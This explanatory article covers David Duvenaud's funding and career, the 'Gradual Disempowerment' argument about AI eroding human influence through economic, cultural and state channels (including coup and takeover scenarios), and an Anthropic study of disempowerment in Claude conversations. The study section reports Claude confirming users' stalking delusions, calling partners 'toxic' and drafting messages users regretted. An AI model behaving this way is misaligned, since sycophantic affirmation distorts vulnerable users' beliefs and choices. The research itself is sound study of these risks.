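# David Duvenaud's AI safety research and the AI2050 Senior Fellowship

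## The AI2050 Senior Fellowship and Duvenaud's funding

David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto professor who studies the risks of advanced AI, does not appear to hold an AI2050 Senior Fellowship. AI2050 is a programme of Schmidt Sciences, a nonprofit that Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Wendy Schmidt founded in 2024. The programme funds researchers whose projects could help make AI beneficial to society by 2050, and its Senior Fellowships go to established researchers. Duvenaud was not among the fellows chosen from 2022 to 2025. Schmidt Sciences chose six Senior Fellows in 2026. Their institutions have identified four of them, and Duvenaud is not one of the four, but he could be one of the other two.

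Duvenaud is an associate professor of computer science and statistics who specialises in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. In 2023 and 2024 he led the Alignment Evaluations team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Alignment means making an AI system or an institution act in line with human interests. According to *David Duvenaud*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he now works mainly on how to keep states and institutions aligned after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

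### How AI2050 works

According to Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community*, the AI2050 programme chooses a new class of fellows each year through closed nominations, so researchers cannot apply. Each award supports a specific project, and the programme favours work that is ambitious, interdisciplinary and hard to fund elsewhere. Every project is meant to address a question that Schmidt Sciences poses as a thought experiment: it is 2050, AI has turned out to be hugely beneficial, so what happened, and which problems did people solve to get there?

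Senior Fellows have already made significant contributions to their field. Early Career Fellows are postdoctoral researchers and professors who do not yet have tenure. Besides funding, they get help meeting people who can use or spread their results. Schmidt Sciences normally sets aside five senior and fifteen early-career awards a year, but it gives more when the nominations are strong enough, as it usually has in recent years.

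The terms have changed from class to class. Schmidt Sciences (2024) promised 25 fellows a total of up to $12 million over two years. The next class had 28 fellows and $18 million over three years, according to the University of Cambridge. The 2026 class also has 28 fellows. It can receive up to $16 million over three years, according to the University of Toronto news story *Chris Maddison awarded AI2050 fellowship to address data scarcity in drug discovery* (1 October 2026). All sums are in US dollars. The last column of the table shows each total divided evenly among the fellows and years.

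| Class | Senior Fellows | Early Career Fellows | Money for the class | Length of award | Average per fellow per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5 | 20 | up to $12 million | two years | at most $240,000 |
| 2025 | 7 | 21 | $18 million | three years | about $214,000 |
| 2026 | 6 | 22 | up to $16 million | three years | at most about $190,000 |

Average funding per fellow per year has fallen since 2024, although each award now lasts longer and is worth more in total.

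An average across all fellows does not show the difference between Senior and Early Career awards, however. David Danks, a philosopher and data scientist at the University of Virginia, will receive $1 million over three years as a 2026 Senior Fellow, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *David Danks Awarded AI2050 Senior Fellowship*. If all six Senior Fellows that year received the same amount, they would take $6 million of the $16 million, leaving at most about $455,000 each for the 22 Early Career Fellows.

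Danks's project is another example of what a senior award can pay for. Most work on beneficial AI tries to build systems that reflect people's existing goals and values. Danks points out that those values may change, because people and AI systems influence each other and both change over time. He plans to study that feedback loop and draw practical guidance from it for designers and regulators. The aim is AI that is beneficial by people's future standards as well as their current ones. Of the 2026 senior projects that fellows' institutions have made public, this one is closest to Duvenaud's current interests, so his subject would fit the programme.

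### Whether Duvenaud is a fellow

Duvenaud was not an AI2050 fellow, Senior or Early Career, in any class from 2022 to 2025. He is not on the list of fellows for those four classes that Schmidt Sciences had on its website in July 2026. The list seems to be complete, because its 24 Senior Fellows and 75 Early Career Fellows add up to 99, the total that the University of Cambridge gave for the programme after the 2025 class joined.

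Two other documents from June 2026 are consistent with this. Schmidt Sciences' *Awardees* lists the people the organisation funds across all its programmes, from astrophysics to biology, and Duvenaud was not among them. That makes it unlikely that he had a Schmidt award under another name that people might loosely call an AI2050 fellowship. His CV on the University of Toronto website did not list an AI2050 award either. A researcher has every reason to put a grant of this size on a CV, so the omission is some evidence that he did not have one.

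None of this can settle the matter for 2026, because the news of that year's fellowships came out in October. The evidence for the new class has to come from the institutions where the fellows work:

- On 1 October the UVA School of Data Science announced Danks's award and put the number of Senior Fellows at six.
- On 19 October ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, congratulated Francis Bach of Inria, the French national institute for computer science, and Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Bach will build a way to audit AI systems from outside, by checking whether the evidence supports an action or whether the system should have deferred. Schölkopf will work on models that learn cause and effect by acting and experimenting.
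- On 30 October Moore and Halpern (2026), in *MIT affiliates named 2026 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Fellows*, added the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, whose project is about turning patterns that AI can detect into theories that scientists can test.

That makes four. Two Senior Fellows remain unidentified, and in principle Duvenaud could be one of them.

It is unlikely that Duvenaud received a Senior Fellowship in the new class. His department, computer science at the University of Toronto, published its story about the class on 1 October, and it was about Chris Maddison, a machine-learning researcher who received an Early Career Fellowship. A year earlier, the department had announced two senior fellowships in the University of Toronto's *Alán Aspuru-Guzik and Sheila McIlraith awarded AI2050 fellowships to advance research* (2025). It would be odd for it to announce a junior colleague's fellowship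 and omit a senior one from the same class.

AI2050 fellows also get their own page on the programme's website. Schmidt Sciences' *Juan Carlos Perdomo*, for example, gives the year and type of a New York University professor's fellowship (2026, Early Career) and describes the project. Web searches bring up no such page for Duvenaud, but this is weaker evidence than the department's news, since search engines can be slow to pick up new pages. The full list of the 2026 class, which Schmidt Sciences published with its announcement, would settle the question.

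Even if one of the two missing names is Duvenaud's, the award could not have paid for the research that made him known in AI safety. In 2025, he and his co-authors published "Gradual Disempowerment", a paper on how people could lose influence over society as AI replaces them. A fellowship announced in October 2026 would fund a new project.

### The fellows Toronto does have

Roger Grosse, who like Duvenaud is an associate professor at the University of Toronto, is a Senior Fellow who works on alignment. Schmidt Sciences chose him in 2024 for a project that addresses two algorithmic problems that stand in the way of showing that an AI model is safe. Duvenaud's recent work is instead about the institutions around the model, which could stop serving people even if every model passed its tests. Awards in Grosse's class last two years, so his is due to end around December 2026 if it began when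 Schmidt Sciences announced it.

Schmidt Sciences lists five more fellows under Toronto for the years up to 2025. Alán Aspuru-Guzik and Sheila McIlraith became Senior Fellows in 2025. The Early Career Fellows are Karina Vold (2022), Nicolas Papernot (2023) and Florian Shkurti (2024). Maddison's award brings the total to seven. In his project, which is unrelated to alignment, he wants to develop methods that learn from many kinds of scientific measurement, because the most valuable data in drug discovery are scarce and expensive to verify.

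### Duvenaud's career and who funds him

Duvenaud took his doctorate at Cambridge and was a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard from 2014 until he joined the University of Toronto in July 2016. In 2017 he helped found the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto. He also holds the Canada Research Chair in Generative Models, which are systems that learn from data such as text, images or molecules to produce new examples. *David Duvenaud*, a profile by the AI safety nonprofit LawZero, also lists best paper awards from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences.

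He also worked in industry for much of this time. He advised the research company Element AI from 2016 to 2019 and was a visiting researcher at Google Brain in Toronto from 2020 to 2022. He vetted young machine-learning companies for the investment firm Radical Ventures, and he helped direct research at Cohere, a developer of language models, on adapting such models to individual users. In August 2022 he co-founded Fable Therapeutics, which designs drugs with generative models.

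Duvenaud's work for Cohere and Radical Ventures ended in June 2023, the month he joined Anthropic, where he stayed until October 2024. In an earlier version of his CV, he describes leading a team of five that designed and built evaluations to meet commitments in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for matching its safety measures to its models' abilities. These commitments concerned "evaluation integrity", meaning whether the company could trust the results of its own tests. This was alignment work in the usual technical sense, with a model as the object of study, and he turned to states and economies afterwards.

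Most of the funding on Duvenaud's CV is Canadian. The largest part comes from CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that appoints AI chairs under the country's national AI strategy. CIFAR's *David Duvenaud* dates his appointment to 2021. The chair was worth C$750,000, and CIFAR renewed it in 2026 for another C$750,000. In 2024 he also received the Schwartz Reisman Chair, worth C$500,000. He co-directs the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society, the University of Toronto's centre for research on how technology affects society.

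Together these chairs come to C$2 million. A chair supports a researcher, who can change direction while holding it, whereas an AI2050 fellowship supports a particular project. When CIFAR first appointed Duvenaud, two years before he went to Anthropic, his research was still mainly on generative models. The Schwartz Reisman Chair and the CIFAR renewal date from the period of his later safety work and are the likelier sources of support for it, although it isn't possible to tell from the sums on a CV which papers they funded.

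David Krueger, who co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment" with Duvenaud, holds an award from Science of Trustworthy AI, which Schmidt Sciences lists as a separate programme from AI2050. A researcher can receive both awards. Maksym Andriushchenko was on the June 2026 list under Science of Trustworthy AI, and in October ELLIS announced that he had become an AI2050 Early Career Fellow. Krueger's award does not make Schmidt Sciences a funder of the paper, since researchers often hold several grants at once and one author's award does not show how the others were paid.

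## How AI could gradually reduce human influence

People could lose control of their societies even if no AI system rebelled or seized power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) argues that this could happen step by step, as AI outcompetes people in work, decision-making, art and even companionship. Governments, companies and other institutions would then have less reason to serve people. The paper has six authors, with Jan Kulveit, a researcher at Charles University in Prague, listed first and Duvenaud last. The group published a shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, at ICML later that year.

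Most research on catastrophic risk from AI deals with people misusing AI, for example to make biological weapons, or with AI systems suddenly turning on people to gain power. Kulveit and colleagues don't assume either of these, or any sudden jump in what AI can do. They think gradually replacing people with AI could still end in human extinction or something comparable, because people need a substantial share of the world's resources to live well and might lose the means to secure even the basics.

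### Explicit control and implicit alignment

Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, and Kulveit and colleagues see two reasons for this. One is explicit control, such as voting and choosing what to buy. The other is implicit alignment, which means that institutions tend to serve people because they need people's work and participation. Duvenaud pointed out in an August 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that even the North Korean government has to feed its farmers and soldiers.

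Implicit alignment is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. Many institutions have harmed people, seizing their property or even committing genocide, but they still relied on human labour and eventually collapsed if they could not meet basic human needs. If AI did the work, that limit would disappear. Explicit control would also weaken, since some of its force comes from institutions' need for human labour. A strike, for example, only works if the employer needs the strikers.

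AI could also make existing faults worse. Duvenaud's example is clickbait. Viewers regret the time they spend on it and producers know it is poor, but a producer who makes long educational videos instead loses views. Giving every producer an obedient AI would not change what the market rewards, and would probably help producers pursue those rewards more effectively.

### The economy

Duvenaud thinks that employing people could become more trouble than their work is worth. Economists often object to predictions of mass unemployment because there is no fixed amount of work to share out. By the principle of comparative advantage, even if machines were better at everything, people could still trade profitably by doing the work where their disadvantage is smallest. Duvenaud accepts this in principle, but he noted that employers do not want to hire 12-year-olds even for a dollar an hour, and that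 adults could come to look just as unreliable next to machines. A hospital that chose a human surgeon over a safer machine would seem reckless, even if its managers wanted to favour people.

Companies would then no longer need to invest in people. Universities exist partly because educated workers produce more, but investors would put their money into machines if those earned higher returns. Wages also spread economic power widely. Most people who lose their savings today can start again by working, but people whose labour had no value would depend on the capital they already owned and on help from the state.

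Duvenaud expects goods and services to become much cheaper at first, and people might live in luxury for a long time while the machine economy grows around them. He expects the danger to come later, when growth makes some basic resource, perhaps land or energy, scarce again. Others might then see an acre that supports one human family as a waste, because the same resources could run millions of virtual beings. This is the most speculative part of the argument, since it depends on who or what governs such an economy far in the future.

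### Culture

People create culture, pass it on and decide which parts to keep. Duvenaud credits Kulveit with developing the part of the argument about culture, which is the least worked out. In the past, groups with very harmful customs tended to die out or adopt better ones. Duvenaud cites the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that rejected violence and sex, as an example. He thinks wealth and the spread of a single global culture had weakened this check before AI arrived.

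Until now, ideas have needed human minds to spread, and AI would weaken that dependence. AI systems that talked mostly to each other could develop norms that few people would endorse, while people got more and more of their ideas from machines.

Duvenaud sees an early sign of where this could lead in OpenAI's attempt to retire GPT-4o when it released GPT-5 in 2025. Many users had formed such strong relationships with the old model that the company could not ignore their protests. He conceded that this was not disempowerment, since people wanted the model and got it. But the episode makes it easier to believe that people will campaign for AI systems to receive resources or even rights.

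Tom Davidson, a researcher at the AI research group Forethought, objected in a written response to the paper that people could still shape culture as consumers. Even if AI wrote all the best books and films, it would write what people wanted as long as they had most of the money. Duvenaud agrees that this market would exist while people had money to spend, but he expects it to become a small part of a culture that machines make mostly for each other. Davidson's point holds at least for the early stages, and it suggests that people are unlikely to lose much control over culture until they have lost much of their economic power.

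### The state

States need people to pay taxes, work and fight. Duvenaud cites the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who says Prussia began to educate its population in the 1700s because armies with muskets were beating knights and poorly armed peasants, and musket armies needed educated soldiers. The elites did not want a more powerful citizenry, but military competition forced them to accept one. Duvenaud argues that if ordinary people gained power because states needed them, they could lose it when states no longer do.

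Automation could raise a state's tax revenue while making the state less dependent on taxing wages. Suppose a state raises 100 units of tax a year, 70 of them from wages. After automation, it raises 160 units, 10 of them from wages.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on wages | 70 | 10 |
| Other taxes | 30 | 150 |
| Total | 100 | 160 |
| Share from wages | 70% | about 6% |

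The state is now richer and could afford to treat its citizens better, but it has much less to fear from them. Before automation, a strike by all workers would have cost it at least 70% of its revenue. After automation, the same strike would still leave it with 150 units if its other taxes held up, which is more than it used to raise in total.

The example does not prove that a state which depends less on workers will represent them less. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent them, but constitutions, courts and political habits also affect how states behave. Duvenaud compares two oil producers with different outcomes. In Saudi Arabia, oil pays for comfortable jobs for a well-connected class, but its members have little political freedom and can lose their positions if they cause trouble. Norway had a strong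 democratic government that committed itself to sharing its oil wealth. So a state can represent its people even when much of its money does not come from their work, at least if it was democratic beforehand. However, Norway is only a partial test because it still needs its people to run the rest of its economy.

Duvenaud also expects governments to have new reasons to restrict their citizens. People without jobs would have more time for politics. If they lived on a universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, the main way to get richer would be to win a bigger payment for their own group. Politics would become more bitter, and governments that could not cope with constant protest might suppress it. Governments would also lose a practical reason to let people move around freely, since people would no longer need to get to work.

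Duvenaud draws his evidence that economic need protects freedom from Canada. In the summer of 2025, New Brunswick banned people from walking in the woods because of the risk of fire, but let industry continue. During the pandemic, truck drivers protested against a vaccine requirement by driving their trucks to the capital and staying for weeks, which nobody could do once trucks drove themselves. These cases show how this might work, but they are too few to show that economic need usually protects freedom.

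### How one loss leads to another

People often use one institution to correct another. Workers who lose income can vote for redistribution, and citizens whose government ignores them can try to change public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these defences could fail together. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of their profits on influencing politicians and the public. If this wins them favourable laws, they can replace more workers and make more money to spend on influence. States could also use AI to shape what their citizens believe, which would make it harder for people to organise.

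Suppose the workers in the invented state ask for limits on automation. Their wages now supply 6% of its revenue, and the AI companies they want to restrain may supply most of the rest. The workers can try to persuade other voters, but those voters may get their news and advice from the same companies' products. Even a sympathetic government might refuse because it fears falling behind countries that automate faster. Duvenaud expects many politicians to promise to protect jobs and then find no workable way to do it.

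Much depends on how fierce that competition is. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud for 80,000 Hours, doubted that rivalry between countries would force governments to take away political rights while their citizens still had money and could organise. Duvenaud conceded that leaders could avoid the race if they saw it coming and coordinated early enough, which makes the outcome depend on political choices as well as technology.

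### Could aligned AI advisers prevent it?

Wiblin also asked why AI systems that were truly aligned with people's interests would not protect them. Such systems could warn people that they were losing influence, tell them how to vote and help them work together. Duvenaud called this the biggest reason for hope, but gave several reasons it might not be enough.

Good advice does not solve every coordination problem. Many people can see a world war coming and still fail to stop it, and companies grow more bureaucratic even though everyone knows this happens. Governments may also refuse to let citizens have AI that is fully loyal to its user, since it could help citizens organise very effective protests or even a coup. Officials might keep the loyal systems for themselves and leave everyone else with restricted versions. Duvenaud also expects better AI to spread gradually and reach powerful people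 first, and he thinks most of them will use it for their own ends.

Wiblin suggested that rival powers could build an AI system to enforce agreements between them, and that each side could inspect it to make sure it would enforce them as promised. Duvenaud agreed that AI would make coordination easier, but he worries that people might lose their influence before such agreements become possible and then have no say in them.

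Duvenaud's examples show that foresight can fail, but not that it usually does. Countries agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, even though those chemicals were useful and profitable. He says it is unclear whether better coordination or stronger competition will win in the long run.

### Would people keep control through property and votes?

Duvenaud argues that even if people own all the AI systems, they can lose out when they no longer understand or run them. He is answering the objection, which Wiblin also raised, that the profits should flow back to people and make them richer than ever. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, yet they missed most of the new wealth. English kings once had absolute power but gradually became figureheads. Ordinary people may not even own much of the AI economy. At the time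 of the interview, most large AI companies were still private, so small investors could not buy shares in them directly.

Duvenaud also doubts that the law could forever stop AI systems from owning property if they became the most productive and persuasive members of society. But he admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" about how people would lose their income from capital, and that people might keep a small share of the economy indefinitely.

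The comparison with the aristocracy supports a weaker conclusion than the one he needs. By his own account, the aristocrats became only a little poorer in absolute terms while the country became much richer, so they lost relative power but did not starve. People with a small share of a vastly larger economy could still live comfortably. Property would fail completely only if the state stopped enforcing people's claims, so this objection depends largely on what happens to politics.

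Duvenaud does not think that votes would be enough to prevent this. He argues that governments rarely let voters decide matters on which the government feels it has no choice. Nobody held a referendum on whether to build nuclear weapons, for example. If votes still mattered, anyone who wanted to get around them would also have a strong incentive to build machines that could change voters' minds.

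### Is the real danger misaligned AI or a power grab?

Some critics think that existing work on AI safety already covers the problem. Commenters debated this under *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One wrote that current technical plans for alignment were necessary but not sufficient. Another disagreed, arguing that gradual disempowerment is exactly the kind of problem that corrigible AI should address. Corrigible AI lets people correct it or shut it down.

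The post treats alignment as the first of two phases. If people succeed at it, they still have to keep control of a world in which AI is better than they are at almost everything. Duvenaud likewise says the paper is more about whether institutions serve people than about a contest between people and AI. A corrigible system would obey a company that was replacing its workers because its rivals were doing the same. The company could stop at any time, but it would lose business if it stopped alone. Corrigibility is valuable because it lets people change course, but it does not give them a reason to do so.

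Another possibility is that gradual disempowerment matters mainly because it would help a few people seize power. Davidson has separately studied how a small group could use AI to stage a coup. Today, plotters have to win over many soldiers, and if someone claims on the radio to be the new president, people can phone soldiers they know to check. Someone who controlled a robot army would not need human soldiers' support.

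Duvenaud largely agrees that events would go this way. He thinks people would most likely lose influence slowly until a coup or some other fast takeover. But he and his co-authors wanted to show that people could end up just as powerless without a sudden takeover, because any party in office would face the same competitive pressures. He would fear a human government that did not need its citizens more than a machine government that needed them. Safeguards against coups would therefore address much of the danger, but not the risk that people lose power entirely through gradual change.

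### Would losing control be bad?

Some people accept the forecast and welcome it because they think AI could be wiser or more deserving than people. They also point out that if people a thousand years ago had fixed their values forever, they would have prevented much moral progress. Duvenaud calls this a moral optical illusion. People judge the past by how far it differs from their current values, so it looks worse the further back they look, and a future with different values would look worse by the same standard.

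Wiblin objected that this assumes there are no moral facts for people to discover. Duvenaud does not believe there are, but he thinks the practical conclusion is the same either way, because competition rewards growth and gives AI systems no reason to care about moral truth. He said a good future might still leave most decisions to AI, as long as people would approve of the results on reflection.

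### Remedies and remaining weaknesses

Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. They call for efforts to protect human influence, ways to estimate how much of it people have already lost, and research on how large numbers of AI systems and institutions affect each other. Measurement looks like the easiest place to start because governments already collect some relevant figures, such as the share of tax that comes from wages.

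In his interview, Duvenaud suggested mechanisms to guarantee that people always receive some of the wealth AI creates. These would need careful design. For example, if the state paid every person a basic income and set no limit on family size, groups could increase their share by having as many children as possible. He also thinks the only stable good outcomes involve strong global coordination, but this frightens him because a mistake at that level could become permanent. Public support is also uncertain. He can imagine a society that regards special protection for humans as prejudice against AI, and in the Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover* he discussed why alignment may become unpopular.

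*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this scenario and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and points out that such accounts assume AI will keep improving without interruption. The argument does need AI to become good enough to replace people in nearly all essential work. If progress stopped short of that, institutions would still depend on people and so have a reason to serve them.

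According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, Duvenaud puts the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%, where doom means the destruction of much of what humanity values. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that the risk is substantial. Their argument is a reason to take the danger seriously, but it provides no basis for calculating a probability as high as his. Duvenaud also acknowledges that any particular scenario sounds far-fetched.

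By October 2026 the idea had reached a wider public. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, researchers urged people to prepare now, and one called gradual disempowerment "a civilization-scale problem". Jay Chooi, whose company Robocurve evaluates the role of robots in the workplace, told CBS that it was at the very top of his list, and that many people feel powerless because solving it would take an effort by the whole of society. In *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*, Landymore (2026) connected the idea to students and others who let chatbots think for them. The paper's concern is broader, because even someone who never used a chatbot would lose influence if employers and governments no longer needed people.

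## Evidence from chatbot use and later research

"Gradual Disempowerment" was an argument about the future and contained little data. A year later, Duvenaud helped study whether chatbots weaken people's control over their own beliefs and choices, a smaller question that researchers can already measure. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude and found a serious risk in fewer than one in a thousand. The risk was much more common when people talked about their personal lives, and users tended to rate the risky conversations higher than others.

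Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic led *Who's in Charge?* and did all the experimental analysis. Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, who had worked together on "Gradual Disempowerment", supervised the project and helped with the writing. The group presented the paper at ICML in 2026.

### What the study counts as disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments do not reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. The definition concerns how people think and act within their circumstances, so a prisoner who understands his position and acts on his own values is empowered in this sense.

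The researchers give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. Each kind of disempowerment would affect the decision differently:

- **Reality distortion:** a chatbot convinces her that the forest is degraded scrubland, when endangered species live there.
- **Value judgment distortion:** she knows the facts, but the conversation pushes her into ranking economic needs above the environment, which is not what she really believes.
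- **Action distortion:** she is short of time and asks the chatbot to write her public comment, which then misstates her position.

Values here mean lasting principles rather than passing preferences. A transcript rarely shows someone's principles, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to distortion. They compare this to seeing a doctor, who controls prescriptions and shapes how patients understand their own health. This creates the potential for disempowerment, but patients only lose out if the doctor acts against their interests.

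Losing a skill does not count as disempowerment unless people need it to understand the world or act on their values. For example, someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered. Deferring to an authority does not count by itself either.

### How the researchers classified the conversations

The researchers randomly sampled 1,499,397 consumer conversations held on Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. About 62% were with Claude Sonnet 4.5. To protect users' privacy, the team used Clio, an Anthropic tool in which Claude models read conversations and researchers see only counts and summaries.

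Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as requests to debug code, and those in which users had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, or about 7%. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of the three kinds of distortion. For example, failing to correct a wrong statistic counted as mild reality distortion potential, and confirming a delusion counted as severe.

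Opus 4.5 also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make disempowerment more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as being in a crisis. Where the potential for disempowerment was moderate or severe, it looked for signs that disempowerment had occurred, such as the user regretting a message that Claude had written.

To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales, for a total of 350 ratings. Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The second measure is lenient because there are only four levels, and a "moderate" rating counts as within one level when the person chose "severe". In a separate check on 5,000 conversations, Haiku 4.5 wrongly removed about 12% of those that Opus 4.5 rated as having moderate or severe disempowerment potential.

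### How common it was

Anthropic's summary of the study, *Disempowerment patterns*, gives the rates for each level of severity. The last column of the table shows the severe rates as expected numbers per million conversations.

| Type of potential | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Severe cases per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | about 760 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | about 480 |
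| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | about 170 |

The rate of severe reality distortion potential was 0.076%, or 760 conversations per million. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, a figure Sharma and colleagues use as an illustration, 76,000 of them would fall into this category.

Adding up the last column could count some conversations more than once. The total number with severe potential would be between 760 per million, if the kinds always occurred together, and about 1,400 per million, if they never did. A reader raised this problem in the comments on *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage*, a forum post announcing the study, and asked how strongly the categories were correlated.

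Rates varied widely by subject. In the paper, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5% for both health and society and culture. Anthropic's chart puts all three slightly higher, with relationships at about 9.5%. The rate was below 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations.

Severe vulnerability was the most common amplifying factor, appearing in about one in 300 conversations. Disempowerment potential tended to rise with the severity of each factor. This is a correlation, and people in a crisis may ask more risky questions.

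### What happened in these conversations

Users usually asked for the answers that put them at risk. Reality distortion potential arose most often when Claude agreed too readily with what users already believed, and Claude seldom invented falsehoods itself. Some users thought relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them and offered technical glitches as proof. Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED", and these beliefs often became more elaborate as the conversation went on.

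In the cases about values, people often asked who was right in an argument with a partner. Claude called some partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" without asking what the user wanted from the relationship. In the cases about actions, it wrote complete messages for users to send to romantic interests, sometimes with instructions to wait three or four hours before replying. Users came back for more messages without learning to write their own.

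The researchers found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and signs of distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users immediately regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Most of those who adopted false beliefs showed no regret and went on believing them.

Sharma and colleagues found no clear cases of a user's value judgments being distorted, but such cases would be very hard to detect because the user would have to notice the change and mention it in the same conversation. They therefore think their figures for actual disempowerment are probably too low. However, they could test this part of the classification on only a handful of real examples.

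### What users thought of it

Claude.ai users can rate an answer with a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than others. The researchers classified 563,612 of them from October 2024 to November 2025. About 80% of the ratings were thumbs up, and the share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs.

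This could be a problem because AI companies typically train a "preference model" to predict which answers people will like, then reward the chatbot for answers that score well. To test whether this encourages disempowerment, the researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used a preference model to select the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger groups. If the model favoured disempowering answers, their share of the selected answers should have risen as the groups grew. The share hardly changed, so this preference model neither encouraged nor discouraged such answers much.

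One example shows how debatable the grading could be. A tired, hungry user with a report due asks the AI to decide what to do next. Both answers tell the user to stop and eat. The grader classed one as disempowering, which then sets out a 45-minute work session, and the other as avoiding disempowerment, which adds that users know their own situation best. The preference model strongly favoured the answer with the work session. Many people would too, and it is hard to see what such a user loses by getting a clear answer to a small question. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their grader sometimes graded identical advice differently because of a phrase like "you know best".

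### Whether the problem is growing

In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. This was partly because people talked more about risky subjects, but the rate also rose within those subjects.

The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it continued over several months, which a new model alone would not explain. Users may have become more comfortable discussing their problems with Claude, or different users may have started rating it. Claude may also have made fewer basic mistakes, so fewer people used the thumbs-down button and personal conversations became a larger share of the sample. Thumbs-up ratings rose from 76% to 84% over the period, which fits this last explanation. The trend is therefore weak evidence that Claude itself became more disempowering.

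The researchers also found that in months when people talked more about mental health, those conversations tended to have more disempowerment potential. This could mean that users are drawn to disempowering conversations, but any two figures that rise over the same year will be correlated, even if neither affects the other.

### How reliable the numbers are

The main weakness is that severe cases are rare enough for a small error rate to produce most of them. One commenter on the forum post suspected that false positives alone might exceed the reported rate. Of every million conversations, about 73,500 got past the first filter. If Opus 4.5 wrongly rated just 1% of these as severe reality distortion, there would be 735 false cases, almost as many as the 760 in the table. A check on 50 conversations cannot rule out an error rate that low, especially since the researchers deliberately included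 many severe ones. The difference between relationships and software is more convincing because it is so large, although a model probably also makes more mistakes when interpreting people's private lives.

The summaries of what happened are less reliable than the counts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* warned outside researchers that Clio, by then renamed Anthropic Insights, tends to "assume the worst" when it describes groups of conversations, and might, for example, call ordinary agreement "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure how common a behaviour is, as Sharma and colleagues did for their main rates. But they identified the most common causes of reality distortion from the group descriptions, so their finding that excessive agreement was the main cause is less certain.

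Sharma and colleagues also note that they studied only one company's consumer chatbot and looked at each conversation separately, so they could not follow users over time or see what they did afterwards. They suggest interviews and randomised trials, and they published their prompts so that other companies could run the same analysis.

Outsiders could not check the results against the original conversations. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo reports that researchers complain about this in AI companies' usage studies in general. Anthropic has since let three outside groups design their own studies of Claude conversations, but they too receive only counts and summaries. In *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), the researchers had to refine their categories on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, because they could not read the Claude conversations.

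According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), a Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks, defined as those that affect other people or are hard to undo, in over half of about 250,000 conversations. People set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations, and they usually adapted what Claude wrote. So people can delegate important work and still stay in charge, which fits the low rates of severe action distortion.

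### From individual users to institutions

The study does not test whether societies are becoming disempowered in the way the 2025 paper describes. Sharma and colleagues say that kind of disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. People who never use a chatbot could still lose their influence, and a chatbot could mislead many people while the economy still depends on them.

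However, the researchers suggest how one could lead to the other. Before people compete with AI systems that work alone, they will probably compete with people who use AI. Suppose a newspaper's writers let a chatbot decide what their articles should argue, and they publish so much faster that they drive out writers who think for themselves. The newspaper would still employ people, but its articles would no longer express what those people value. Conversations alone cannot show whether this is happening, so researchers would have to compare the work of people who use AI with that of people who don't, and see which group succeeds.

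The study also leaves out much of the use that matters most to the 2025 argument. Another commenter asked why the researchers excluded help with coding. The researchers regard purely technical work as having little to do with disempowerment, which makes sense under their definition. But the earlier paper's main concern is people losing economic importance, and a programmer who gives Claude more and more of his job is closer to that than someone who asks for advice about a breakup.

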